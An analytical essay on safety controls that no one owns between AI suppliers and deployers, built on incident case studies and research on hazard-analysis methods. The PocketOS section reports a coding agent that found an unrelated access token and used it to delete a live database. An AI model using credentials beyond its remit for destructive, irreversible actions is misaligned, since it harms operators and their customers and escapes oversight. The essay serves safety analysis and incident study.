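Uber built its driving system and ran the test cars itself, so the Tempe crash reveals little about gaps between suppliers and their customers. Five other cases help to show where such gaps arise: a hospital alert for sepsis, an airline's chatbot, a coding agent that deleted a company's database, a theft of data through a sales chatbot, and a hiring chatbot with a very weak password. In the first three, the organisation using the AI could probably have found the gap by asking a routine question and then looking up or testing the answer. In the fourth, a supplier held part of the answer. The fifth is included as a contrast, because someone owned the password control but failed to carry it out.

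### Five questions for every case

1. Which control was missing or ineffective?
2. Which parties could have held it, and did any of them meet the four conditions of ownership?
3. What did people know before the harm?
4. Which step of a method would have asked about the control?
5. Could the analyst have got the answer?

The answers are judgements made in hindsight, which is also a problem with the analyses of Tempe. Anyone who knows that thieves stole an access token can find a method step that points to tokens. As a partial safeguard, the answer to the fourth question is always a step that analysts apply routinely, such as a guideword or a check for missing feedback. The answers may still be too optimistic about how a real team would have responded to that step.

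### A sepsis alert that many hospitals never tested

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic was both developer and integrator, and hundreds of US hospitals became deployers.

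A common measure of such a model is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from tests at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, compared the model's scores with patient outcomes at their own hospital. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

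The model also performed poorly at some sites other than Michigan. The meta-analysis pooled three outside studies and got an AUROC of 0.65, with differences between sites far larger than chance would produce. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model worked well at some sites and hardly at all at others, and a hospital could not tell from Epic's figures which result to expect.

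These studies measured the model's accuracy and do not identify a patient it harmed. The concern is that staff may take the absence of an alert as reassurance and treat a patient late.

The missing control was a test on each hospital's own patients. Epic could not run it without the hospital's records. The hospital had those records and could decide whether to switch the alerts on. A large teaching hospital also had people able to do the analysis, though a small one might not. Usually, no one at the hospital had a duty to run the test, since health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them themselves (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A hospital that assumed Epic's testing was enough was in the same position as the hospital in the discharge-summary example.

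In step 2 of STPA, an analyst would have asked how a hospital knows that the alerts are good enough to use. Many hospitals relied on a figure from three other sites. They could have discovered from their own records that the scores were poor, without any confidential information from Epic. They did not need to know about one suspected fault, which was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input even though doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection.

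### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that it also trains on local data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

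This is a real improvement, but the local test is still necessary. The model caught 60% of sepsis cases at a score threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases and might not have known.

AUROC also doesn't show how many alerts are false. Among 1,000 Michigan patients, about 41 have sepsis that the model could have predicted. At the 60% setting, the model flags about 25 of them. It also wrongly flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163 people. Only 25 of the 188 flagged patients, or 13%, have sepsis. Nurses and doctors have to deal with the other 163, and if the hospital hasn't planned for this, they may stop taking the alerts seriously.

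The first hour is another gap. Epic recommends disregarding early scores for patients who don't yet have a blood count, because those scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left them out. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all cases. Emergency doctors presumably watch for sepsis in that hour anyway, but if a hospital expects the alert to do it, nobody is covering those patients. The developer knows about this limitation and the deployer has to plan around it, so it belongs in any handover between them.

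In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, by Epic's count. Some may have tested it and been satisfied, since it reached 0.84 at one of the four systems. Others may not have tested it. Either way, publishing the gap in a medical journal did not ensure that every hospital had someone responsible for it.

### An airline chatbot that contradicted the airline

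Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two flights and applied, but the airline refused. The chatbot's answer had linked to an Air Canada webpage that ruled out claims after travel.

The account comes from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

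The missing control was a comparison of the chatbot's answers with the fare rules, repeated whenever either changed. Air Canada had the authority and information to do this, because both texts were on its own website, and it surely had the money. The decision doesn't establish whether anyone there had accepted responsibility for the check. The airline's argument to the tribunal suggests that nobody had, but a legal defence prepared after a complaint is poor evidence of how the company divided its work in 2022. The tribunal also decided the case on written submissions, and Air Canada submitted very little. Rivers's finding about reasonable care is a legal conclusion, and he did not investigate how the airline managed its chatbot.

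A HAZOP team would have found the problem quickly. It would have examined the flow of fare information from the airline to the customer, where the intent is that the customer hears the current rule. The team would then have applied the guideword "other than", considered what happens if the customer hears a different rule, and had to ask who would notice. In practice the customer noticed, after paying. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

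An analyst could have tested this from any computer by asking the chatbot about each fare rule and reading the matching page. Whether one such test would have been enough depends on how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal. If it chose from stored answers, someone had to update them whenever a rule changed. If it composed new answers, it could have been correct one day and wrong the next, and only regular sampling would have caught that. The decision mentions no outside supplier, so the gap may have been between two departments rather than two companies.

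In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. An update would help future customers, but earlier customers could have read the same answer and paid the full fare. Finding them is a separate control. The hospital in the discharge-summary example lacked this control, because it had nobody to trace the patients who had already gone home.

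### A coding agent that deleted a database

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on servers belonging to a cloud company called Railway. (In the year's better-known agent incident, the subject of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents were taking part in one developer's own evaluation.)

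PocketOS's founder, Crane (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and a Railway employee, Abdelwahab (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), agree on the main events. The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a storage disk on Railway's servers. It searched the computer, found an access token in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a command to delete the volume, which held live data.

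Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it could delete anything. PocketOS had also been relying on Railway's backups of the volume, which were stored on that same volume. Its next most recent backup was three months old.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway then recovered the data, apparently all of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

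Several controls could have prevented this or limited the damage:

| Control | Who could have held it | What each side relied on |
|---|---|---|
| A delay before deletion takes effect | Railway | Its website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but commands sent by programs took effect at once |
| A token that can do only its own job | Railway to offer it, PocketOS to choose it | PocketOS thought the token was limited; Railway left the choice to the customer |
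| A backup stored somewhere else | PocketOS or Railway | PocketOS counted on Railway's backups |
| A block on destructive commands by the agent | Cursor or PocketOS | PocketOS counted on written rules in Cursor and in its own project |

The two companies disagree about the second row. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. They may partly be talking about different things, because limiting a token to one environment doesn't limit it to one kind of action. Users were confused too. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one comment calls the tokens' reach "pretty dangerous" and another expresses a wish for keys with a narrower scope.

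The first row shows the clearest unowned gap. PocketOS needed a delay but couldn't add one. Railway had the authority and the means to add it, and did so within days. It hadn't seen the need earlier because its interface for programs had mostly been used by scripts, whose developers had already decided what to delete. Railway was therefore assuming that its customers would make that decision before using the interface. ISO 26262, a standard for cars, would require a supplier to write down this kind of assumption about how customers will use a component.

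An analyst using STPA would routinely ask whether the controller could delete a volume when it shouldn't, but only if "delete a volume" was in the diagram. PocketOS might easily have left it out, because the diagram shows only intended channels and nobody intended the agent to have one to Railway. The agent created that channel with a token it found. A team would have found the token if it had included Railway and listed everything that could act on the live data, but a diagram of only the agent, the code and the staging system would have given it no arrow to examine.

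PocketOS and Railway could have found these gaps beforehand. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS could have checked in a few minutes whether the token could delete volumes, by creating an empty one and trying to delete it with the token. Railway was even better placed to find the gaps, because listing every way to delete a volume would have shown that one of them had no delay.

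Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent says it guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model wrote this afterwards in reply to a question, so it's weak evidence of why the agent acted. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident, and Crane wrote in anger, before the data was recovered. But Crane and Abdelwahab largely agree that written instructions to a model can't be the only protection, and that limits must be built into the access tokens and the system that carries out the command.

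PocketOS didn't know about one of its controls, the off-site copies of all data that Railway keeps in case of disasters such as a fire. Crane writes that for more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. A customer planning for an emergency would have wanted to know beforehand that those copies existed and how long it takes to use them.

### Stolen tokens and hundreds of companies' records

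Drift is an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, connects it to each company's account at Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. Drift stores a token for each connection, and anyone who has the token can get into the account without a password. In 2025, attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy customer records.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
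|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders use Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing code. They download code and add a guest user |
| 8 to 18 August | Having taken tokens from Drift's cloud systems, they copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft announces a "security issue" and asks customers to reconnect Drift, without mentioning stolen tokens |
| 23 August | Cloudflare, an internet security company that used Drift, learns that it is affected |
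| 26 August | Google publicly warns of the theft |

The first row comes from Salesloft's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The dates of the notices come from Krebs on Security (2025) and Cloudflare (2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. This is an AI incident only in that the thieves got in through an AI product; they did not trick the chatbot or exploit its language model. It belongs here because AI products increasingly need this kind of access to be useful.

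Two controls failed. The first, keeping the tokens safe, was Salesloft's job. Salesloft held the tokens, ran the systems they were in and could change how it stored them, so this looks like an owned control that failed. The second was limiting the damage from a stolen token, and its ownership is much less clear. A customer could have restricted what Drift was able to read, or watched for a chat tool suddenly copying large numbers of records. Salesforce could have watched for the same thing across all its customers. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's platform, so from Salesforce's point of view the requests used a valid token and were for data that the token allowed.

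Cloudflare used Salesforce to handle support requests, in which customers sometimes include their own access tokens. A Cloudflare customer could therefore have lost a secret through Drift, a sales chatbot belonging to a company it had never dealt with. The customer could not have put Drift in any diagram, but Cloudflare could have, and it could also have assigned someone to remove secrets from old support requests.

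A bow-tie diagram suits this problem. The event in the middle is "an outsider has a working token", and the analysts ask which barriers remain on the right-hand side and who owns each one. For most customers the list would have been short: a limit on what the token can read, an alarm for unusual copying, and a quick way to cancel the token. A customer could check the first two by looking at its settings and asking its staff. But it would have to treat a chat window on its marketing pages as part of the system that protects its customer records, which a team that looked only at Salesforce would probably not have done.

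The third barrier depended on Salesloft. Customers could cancel a token by reconnecting Drift, but they had to know to do it. The first notice came 12 days after the copying began and two days after the last copying that Google had dated.

Only Salesloft could have discovered the earlier intrusion, and a monthly review of its user list might have revealed the new guest user. A customer who asked in July whether the tokens were safe would probably have been told yes, perhaps by someone who believed it. CyberScoop reported that after the theft Salesloft, whose investigators were still checking their findings, did not explain how the intruders got into its GitHub account or what they did in its systems. Those unfinished checks are an innocent explanation for the silence, which doesn't prove that Salesloft would have refused to answer a customer beforehand. It does suggest that customers should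 not rely on getting a full answer to keep themselves safe.

### A weak password that had an owner

McDonald's restaurants in the United States recruit staff through a website called McHire, where applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot from Paradox.ai. According to SC Media's *McDonald's 'McHire' chatbot records accessed via '123456' password*, two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, got into the system in 2025 through a test account whose password was "123456". They could access up to 64 million records, with names, email addresses and phone numbers.

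Paradox.ai had created the account for testing in 2019. In a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), it admitted that nobody had logged in since and that the account should have been closed. The company believes that only the two researchers used it. If so, the exposure was dangerous but led to no known theft, and applicants were lucky that honest people found it first.

Closing an old test account is a control with an obvious owner. The account was in Paradox.ai's own system, so the company had the authority to close it. Its own list of accounts and login dates held the information it needed, without notice from a supplier. Closing an account costs almost nothing. The remaining condition is duty, and Entrepreneur's *Hackers Access Personal Data of Millions of McDonald's Job Applicants* quotes the company's chief legal officer as saying "We own this." People can say that after the fact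 about something they had never thought of as their job, but it is hard to imagine Paradox.ai arguing in 2024 that somebody else was supposed to manage its test accounts.

McDonald's also had a role. Tony Smales, a technology consultant quoted by Communications of the ACM, puts the first duty of care on Paradox.ai but describes McDonald's as the "data controller", the party that privacy law treats as deciding how the data are used. McDonald's staff could have asked Paradox.ai to show that it reviewed old accounts, though Paradox.ai would still have been responsible for them.

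A RACI chart would not have revealed the problem, because it would have listed Paradox.ai as accountable for managing accounts and nobody would have disputed that. Comparing each party's answers would have missed it for the same reason. STPA might have done better, because it also examines whether owned controls work. Granting access is a continuing action, so analysts ask whether it could last too long, as it did with the test account, which was still open after six years. An ordinary security audit, in which somebody reads through the list of accounts, would have found the account with much less effort.

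Paradox.ai's exposure was mostly the result of one company's failure to do routine cleanup. From the outside it looks like a failure between organisations, because it involved an AI product, a supplier, a famous customer and millions of people. The difference matters for anyone who counts incidents as evidence for the methods.

### The results side by side

The cases fall into three groups, with the Paradox.ai password included as a contrast. In the first group, the method directly prompts analysts to ask the relevant question. In the second, it does so only if they drew the boundary of the analysis widely enough. In the third, a party has the necessary information but does not share it. Drift has two rows because its two controls fall into different groups.

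| Case | Control | Did anyone own it? | Step that would have asked | Where the answer was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model | Test on the hospital's own patients | Often nobody had accepted the duty | STPA, step 2: what tells the hospital that the alerts are good enough? | The hospital's records | Asks directly |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Compare answers with the fare rules | The airline in law; unclear in practice | HAZOP, "other than": could the customer hear a different rule? | The airline's website | Asks directly |
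| PocketOS's database | Delay deletions sent by programs | No | STPA, step 3: could something delete a volume when it shouldn't? | Railway's documentation, or a short test | Asks only with a wide boundary |
| Drift, after a theft | Limit and watch what a token can do | Unclear, and probably different for each customer | Bow-tie: which barriers remain, and who owns them? | The customer's own settings and staff | Asks only with a wide boundary |
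| Drift, before the theft | Keep the tokens safe | Salesloft, which failed | STPA, step 4: why might the protection not work? | Salesloft | Information not shared |
| Paradox.ai's password | Close old test accounts | Paradox.ai, which failed | STPA, step 3: could access go on too long? | Paradox.ai's list of accounts | Asks directly, but the gap was not unowned |

Most of these results would change if a different party did the analysis. Railway could have found the missing delay without drawing a wide boundary, because both ways of deleting a volume belonged to it. If McDonald's did the analysis, the forgotten test account would move to the group where a supplier holds the information. In the Epic and Air Canada cases, the deployer already had everything it needed to find the gap, and the simplest explanation is that nobody thought it was their job to look.

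The table can't give a success rate, because it includes only five cases that somebody investigated and published in detail. This selection favours gaps that are easy to explain afterwards, and leaves out incidents that companies settled quietly and deployments where a missing control has not yet hurt anyone. The table also shows only the question that turned out to matter in each case. A real analysis of PocketOS would have raised dozens of others, on subjects such as payments, logins and lost laptops, and a small company with a few hours to spare might well have started with one of those.

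## How well do the methods perform when tested?

Researchers can estimate how often a method finds gaps by asking people to analyse a system and comparing their findings with an expert list. Past incidents can't provide this estimate, because everyone who analyses them knows what went wrong. In the few tests that used an expert list, people working alone agreed only partly with the experts, and only partly with their own analyses from a few weeks earlier. Google's engineers describe more encouraging results with STPA, but they don't report how many problems it missed.

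### Counting hits and misses

Suppose researchers give an analyst 100 descriptions of things that might go wrong with the hospital's discharge-summary tool. Experts have judged 20 of them to be real risks, but the analyst doesn't know which. The analyst also picks 20, and 12 of these are on the experts' list.

| | On the experts' list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst picks it | 12 hits | 8 false alarms |
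| Analyst leaves it out | 8 misses | 72 correct rejections |

The *hit rate* is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the *false alarm rate* is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Either figure can mislead on its own, because an analyst who picked all 100 descriptions would have a perfect hit rate. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) combines all four numbers, with H for hits, M for misses, F for false alarms and C for correct rejections:

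$$\text{MCC} = \frac{H \times C - F \times M}{\sqrt{(H+F)(H+M)(C+F)(C+M)}}$$

A score of 1 means that the analyst and the experts agree about everything, 0 means that their choices are unrelated, and −1 means that they disagree about everything. In the example:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{12 \times 72 - 8 \times 8}{\sqrt{20 \times 20 \times 80 \times 80}} = \frac{800}{1600} = 0.5$$

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, call 0.2 a weak correlation, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong.

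A second analyst picks 70 descriptions, including all 20 on the experts' list. This analyst has no misses but 50 false alarms, and scores only 0.33. The hospital might still prefer the second analyst's list, because it can often rule out a false alarm with a phone call, while a miss could injure a patient. But a small hospital that had to make 50 such calls might give up before reaching an important risk. The coefficient doesn't account for these consequences, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more useful analysis.

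Comparing an analyst with experts is a test of *validity*. Researchers also test *reliability*, either by having the same person repeat the analysis some weeks later or by comparing different people's analyses. They can use the same formula, with the other analysis in place of the experts' list. A reliable analysis can still be wrong, since someone who never thinks of model updates will leave them out both times. But if reliability is poor, whether the hospital hears about a gap depends on who did the analysis or when.

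### Why an expert list is an imperfect standard

Experts also overlook risks, which can make an analyst's score too low. Suppose five of the first analyst's eight false alarms were real risks missing from the experts' list. The corrected list would have 25 risks, and the same analysis would have 17 hits, 8 misses and 3 false alarms. Its score would rise from 0.5 to 0.69.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If the experts and the analyst both miss a risk, it counts as a correct rejection and improves the score. A gap can be unowned because nobody has thought of the control that would fill it, so an expert list is least reliable for some of the most important unowned gaps.

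The number of correct rejections is also somewhat arbitrary. If the researchers had added 900 absurd descriptions and the analyst had ignored them all, the false alarm rate would have fallen below 1% and the MCC would have risen to 0.59. A real analysis has no list to choose from, so nobody can count the things an analyst was right to leave out. Hulme and colleagues acknowledge that the low false alarm rates in their own study came from the large number of correct rejections. Hit rates are easier to interpret because they don't depend on that number.

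### STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS

The most relevant test is *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022), which compared three methods for finding risks in advance: STPA, Net-HARMS and EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links). In EAST-BL, analysts draw the links between tasks, people and information, then ask what would happen if each link broke.

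Three groups of participants used the methods on two occasions. The researchers measured reliability by comparing each person's first and second analyses, and validity by comparing participants' analyses with a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between them. If "weak" and "moderate" mean the same as in the 2023 study, typical scores were between about 0.2 and 0.5, so the first analyst in the hospital example would have been among the better performers.

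STPA's longer list is a modest point in its favour. It may include real risks that the other methods missed, but a list can also be long because it contains many false alarms. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, because a test can miss a small difference. The result does rule out relying on one person's single use of any of the three methods. *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) had reported similar scores for Net-HARMS alone, possibly from the same participants, so the two results may not be independent.

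A smaller comparison favoured STPA more clearly. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, by McCormack, Read and Hulme, four analysts each applied a different method (STPA, Net-HARMS, EAST-BL or FRAM) to a hypothetical manual job. STPA had the highest hit rate and MCC, and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But with only one analyst per method, STPA could have done best because its analyst was the most skilled. Analysts can differ widely, as Simpson's students did with their responsibility models.

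### Combining several people's analyses

In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Net-HARMS), Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared the findings of two groups of participants with an expert analysis. Individuals in both groups performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the groups' analyses. They conclude that Net-HARMS achieved high validity when used this way.

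Pooling several people's findings can help. If three people each had the first analyst's 60% hit rate and made their choices independently, the chance that all three would miss a given risk would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. Together they would find about 19 of the 20 risks, but they would also raise about 22 false alarms instead of 8.

Hulme and colleagues worry about those extra false alarms. They argue that if a method is unreliable, combining analyses adds errors as well as hits, and "aggregating noise produces more of it". This is a serious objection if people act on the combined list without checking it. But when subject matter experts in the Net-HARMS study re-examined the participants' false alarms, they judged that some might be credible risks. Discarding everything missing from the reference analysis could therefore have removed real risks.

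Although subject matter experts reviewed the reference analysis, Dallat and Salmon produced it, and both helped design Net-HARMS. They could have been more likely to include the kinds of risk that their method is good at finding. Their result is still a good reason to have several people work separately before combining their findings.

Pooling helps less when people share a blind spot. If three of the hospital's managers all assume that the model never changes, the chance that all three miss the problem is close to 100%, not 6%. A manager, a ward pharmacist and one of the integrator's engineers would make a better group because they know different things.

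### Thirty people analyse the Uber crash

Researchers have also tested methods for analysing past accidents. In a 2023 study by Hulme and colleagues, participants analysed the Uber crash in Tempe using AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method in which analysts match the causes of an accident to a network of tasks.

The participants worked in safety or human factors, but most had little or no experience with the methods. Testing took place over two one-day workshops, four weeks apart. Participants received training, practised on a ferry disaster, then had an hour to apply each method to the Uber crash, alone under exam conditions. Of the 43 people who came to the first workshop, 30 completed both and produced usable results.

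The researchers gave participants a list of contributing factors, so participants did not have to discover what had gone wrong. They also provided a finished control structure for CAST and a finished task network for AcciNet. The table shows what participants did with this material and the average MCC when the researchers compared analyses.

| Method | Task | Agreement with own earlier analysis | Agreement with other people's analyses |
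|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Place 37 factors at eight levels, then draw links between them | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CAST | Match 17 factors to 14 control and feedback channels, then classify each failure | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | Match 35 factors to 19 tasks, then classify each failure | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The last column comes from ten of the more experienced participants. None of the methods reached the 80% hit rate that the researchers considered acceptable. CAST produced significantly more agreement between participants than the other two. Hulme and colleagues think the ready-made control structure and CAST's simple categories may explain the difference, and they suggest that CAST may suit practitioners who work alone or in small teams.

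Drawing links was the hardest task. On average, only 36% of the links that people drew in their second AcciMap matched ones they had drawn four weeks earlier. When links drawn by different people were compared, the average match was 27%. This matters for unowned gaps because the links show how one party's decision affects a safeguard that another party relies on. Two people could agree that Uber had switched off Volvo's braking and that Arizona required no safety plan, yet disagree about whether the two facts were connected.

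These scores may also be too high, because placing a known failure on a diagram is easier than thinking to ask about it. Hulme and colleagues expect that agreement would have been lower without the ready-made models, which people doing a real analysis have to draw themselves.

Agreement with experts was no better. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared participants' use of the same three methods with an expert analysis. The results were moderate and similar across the methods, and the researchers judged them unsatisfactory.

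Two other studies also found that analysts using the same method reached different results. Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019), as summarised by Hulme and colleagues, compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The causes that analysts identified overlapped by 65% with CAST and 38% with AcciMap. Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) had three teams draw AcciMaps in healthcare, and the teams drew 15, 21 and 31 links. They agreed more about what happened among front-line staff than about failures higher up in the organisation. If that pattern is general, people will find it easier to agree that a clinician missed an omission than that nobody had the job of retesting the tool.

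### Four methods in automated mines

A study led from the University of Queensland more closely resembled how companies work, because people from industry analysed a system together. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* describes how Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tried four methods on three cases: driverless haul trucks, an automated underground coal-cutting system and a remotely controlled processing plant. Each case had a one-day workshop with eight or nine participants.

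Two of the methods were FMECA and STPA. In the third, HAZID (hazard identification), a group lists unwanted events with their causes, consequences and controls. The fourth, SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience), focuses on how people might respond to a situation, such as by following the procedure, copying a colleague, guessing or putting the task off.

Participants found HAZID easy to use and the most useful for identifying threats. They rated SAfER best for judging how serious a problem could be and suggesting responses, and it had the highest overall effectiveness. The researchers saw STPA as narrower, but suited to detailed work on "control system design holes". They concluded that no single method was enough across all the cases, and that combining parts of several methods might be better than carrying out two or more in full.

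The results depend heavily on participants' opinions. Participants can say whether a method was easy or seemed useful, but they can't report hazards they never noticed. The timetable may also have put STPA at a disadvantage. Each method had 75 minutes for its introduction and use, which is very little for STPA, whose control structure can take days to master. STPA also always came last, starting at 2:15 pm, when participants may have been tired.

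Still, a hospital with one day to spare would face a similar choice, and HAZID's ease of use would matter a great deal. The hospital could also follow the researchers' suggestion to draw an interaction diagram first, as in STPA, and then search it with a simpler method. Drawing the diagram would make the group consider which companies and people affect the drafting tool before anyone started listing hazards.

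The results of other comparisons are similarly mixed. Two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA covers the most important hazards, according to *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*. A comparison for mobile robots found STPA superior to bow-tie diagrams but recommended using both, and one for automatic car brakes found advantages and disadvantages in STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and FRAM. There is little other evidence. Hassall and colleagues screened more than 600 papers on these and similar methods and kept 20.

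### Google's experience with STPA

Google first used STPA in 2020, to look for software flaws that could interrupt its services. In an article for USENIX, a computing systems association, Google engineers illustrate the method with a 2021 outage.

Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, a program called the quota rightsizer reduces the quota automatically. In 2021 the rightsizer received incorrect information that made a critical service appear to need far less than it was using. The rightsizer worked as designed and calculated a quota that was much too low.

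Google's designers had foreseen that a quota reduction might be wrong, so the system delayed each one for several weeks to give people time to intervene. But the system never notified anyone of the pending change. The new quota took effect, and the service suffered a significant outage.

In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus, a technical writer at Google, describes what appears to be the same event. In this version, the delay was 30 days and there were indicators of the coming change, but no engineer was monitoring them. The two accounts suggest slightly different remedies, either creating a warning if none existed or assigning someone to watch the indicators if they did. In both cases, the delay depended on a second control, a person who would look at the pending change and stop it if necessary, and neither account identifies anyone with that duty.

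Analysts using STPA would ask how the rightsizer could reduce a quota below what a service needs, and how anyone would know it had happened. The engineers report that Google's teams had paid much more attention to calculating quotas correctly than to the information used in the calculation. They found the same imbalance in other systems. But they don't claim that anyone had applied STPA to the rightsizer before the outage, so this example has the same hindsight problem as the analyses of Tempe.

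The engineers also report using STPA on some of Google's most complex systems and finding hundreds of scenarios that could have caused problems, before any of them led to an outage. Each analysis took engineer-weeks. In an earlier pilot, described by Falzone and Thomas in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That figure would be more informative alongside the total number of major incidents, since preventing four out of five would be much more impressive than preventing four out of 100.

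### A flaw found before launch

Google's best evidence comes from a system, not yet built, that would read files of road closures and update Google Maps. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein recalls that everyone who reviewed the design had approved it. Klein then asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA, and they found about three gaps.

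One gap arose because the designers had assumed that the previous file of closures always matched the map. To detect changes, the system would compare each new file with the previous one and add any closure that appeared only in the new file. Suppose a file contained a new closure for a parade, but the attempt to add it to the map failed. The next file would also contain the closure, so the system would find no difference between the two files and would never try again. Google Maps could then send drivers into the parade.

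This is better evidence than an analysis of a past outage, because nobody knew the answer in advance and ordinary review had missed the flaw. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) reports that the analysis took 26 engineer-hours, compared with months for dealing with such defects once a system is in use. It also credits STPA with preventing an incident. That goes a little further than the evidence, since testing before launch or another hour and a half of ordinary review might have found the flaw.

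### How much weight Google's account can bear

Google's reports come from people who use STPA, teach it and want others to adopt it. Their findings may still be true, and Google presumably benefits from STPA, since its engineers have spent years using it. But the reports don't compare teams that used STPA with similar teams that didn't, or list the problems STPA missed. They can therefore show that STPA finds real flaws, but not what share of the flaws it finds.

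Google has also changed the method. In the podcast, Jeffrey Snover, another Google engineer, explains that the original approach requires designers to solve every problem, as they would for a nuclear plant, and that this doesn't suit commercial software. Klein's team prioritizes problems partly by what they cost to fix. A hospital that did the same could reasonably make the cheap fixes first, but it should not postpone closing a dangerous gap just because another company would have to pay for it.

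Few organisations have Google's advantages. Its analysts have expert help, and they can talk to the people who built a system, read its code and get the company to change it. Holthaus reports that two days was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure. When Google offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, about half of those who registered came, and most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. If engineers at Google struggle to start after three days of training, a hospital's managers will probably need someone experienced to lead them.

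These differences help explain why Google is enthusiastic about the methods even though the test scores were weak. In the 2023 test, people who had just learned the methods worked alone for an hour, and the researchers measured how closely they agreed with one another. At Google, groups that include system experts work for hours or weeks, and the engineers count what the groups find. The methods plausibly work better for a well-informed group than for a novice working alone, but no study has compared the two using the same system and the same list of known flaws.

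### Unowned gaps between companies

None of these tests measured how well a method finds controls that fall between organisations in an AI deployment and have no owner. The Uber study had a similar subject, since several controls in that crash had no owner, but it scored participants on whether they agreed about where factors belonged, not on whether they discovered who should have held a control.

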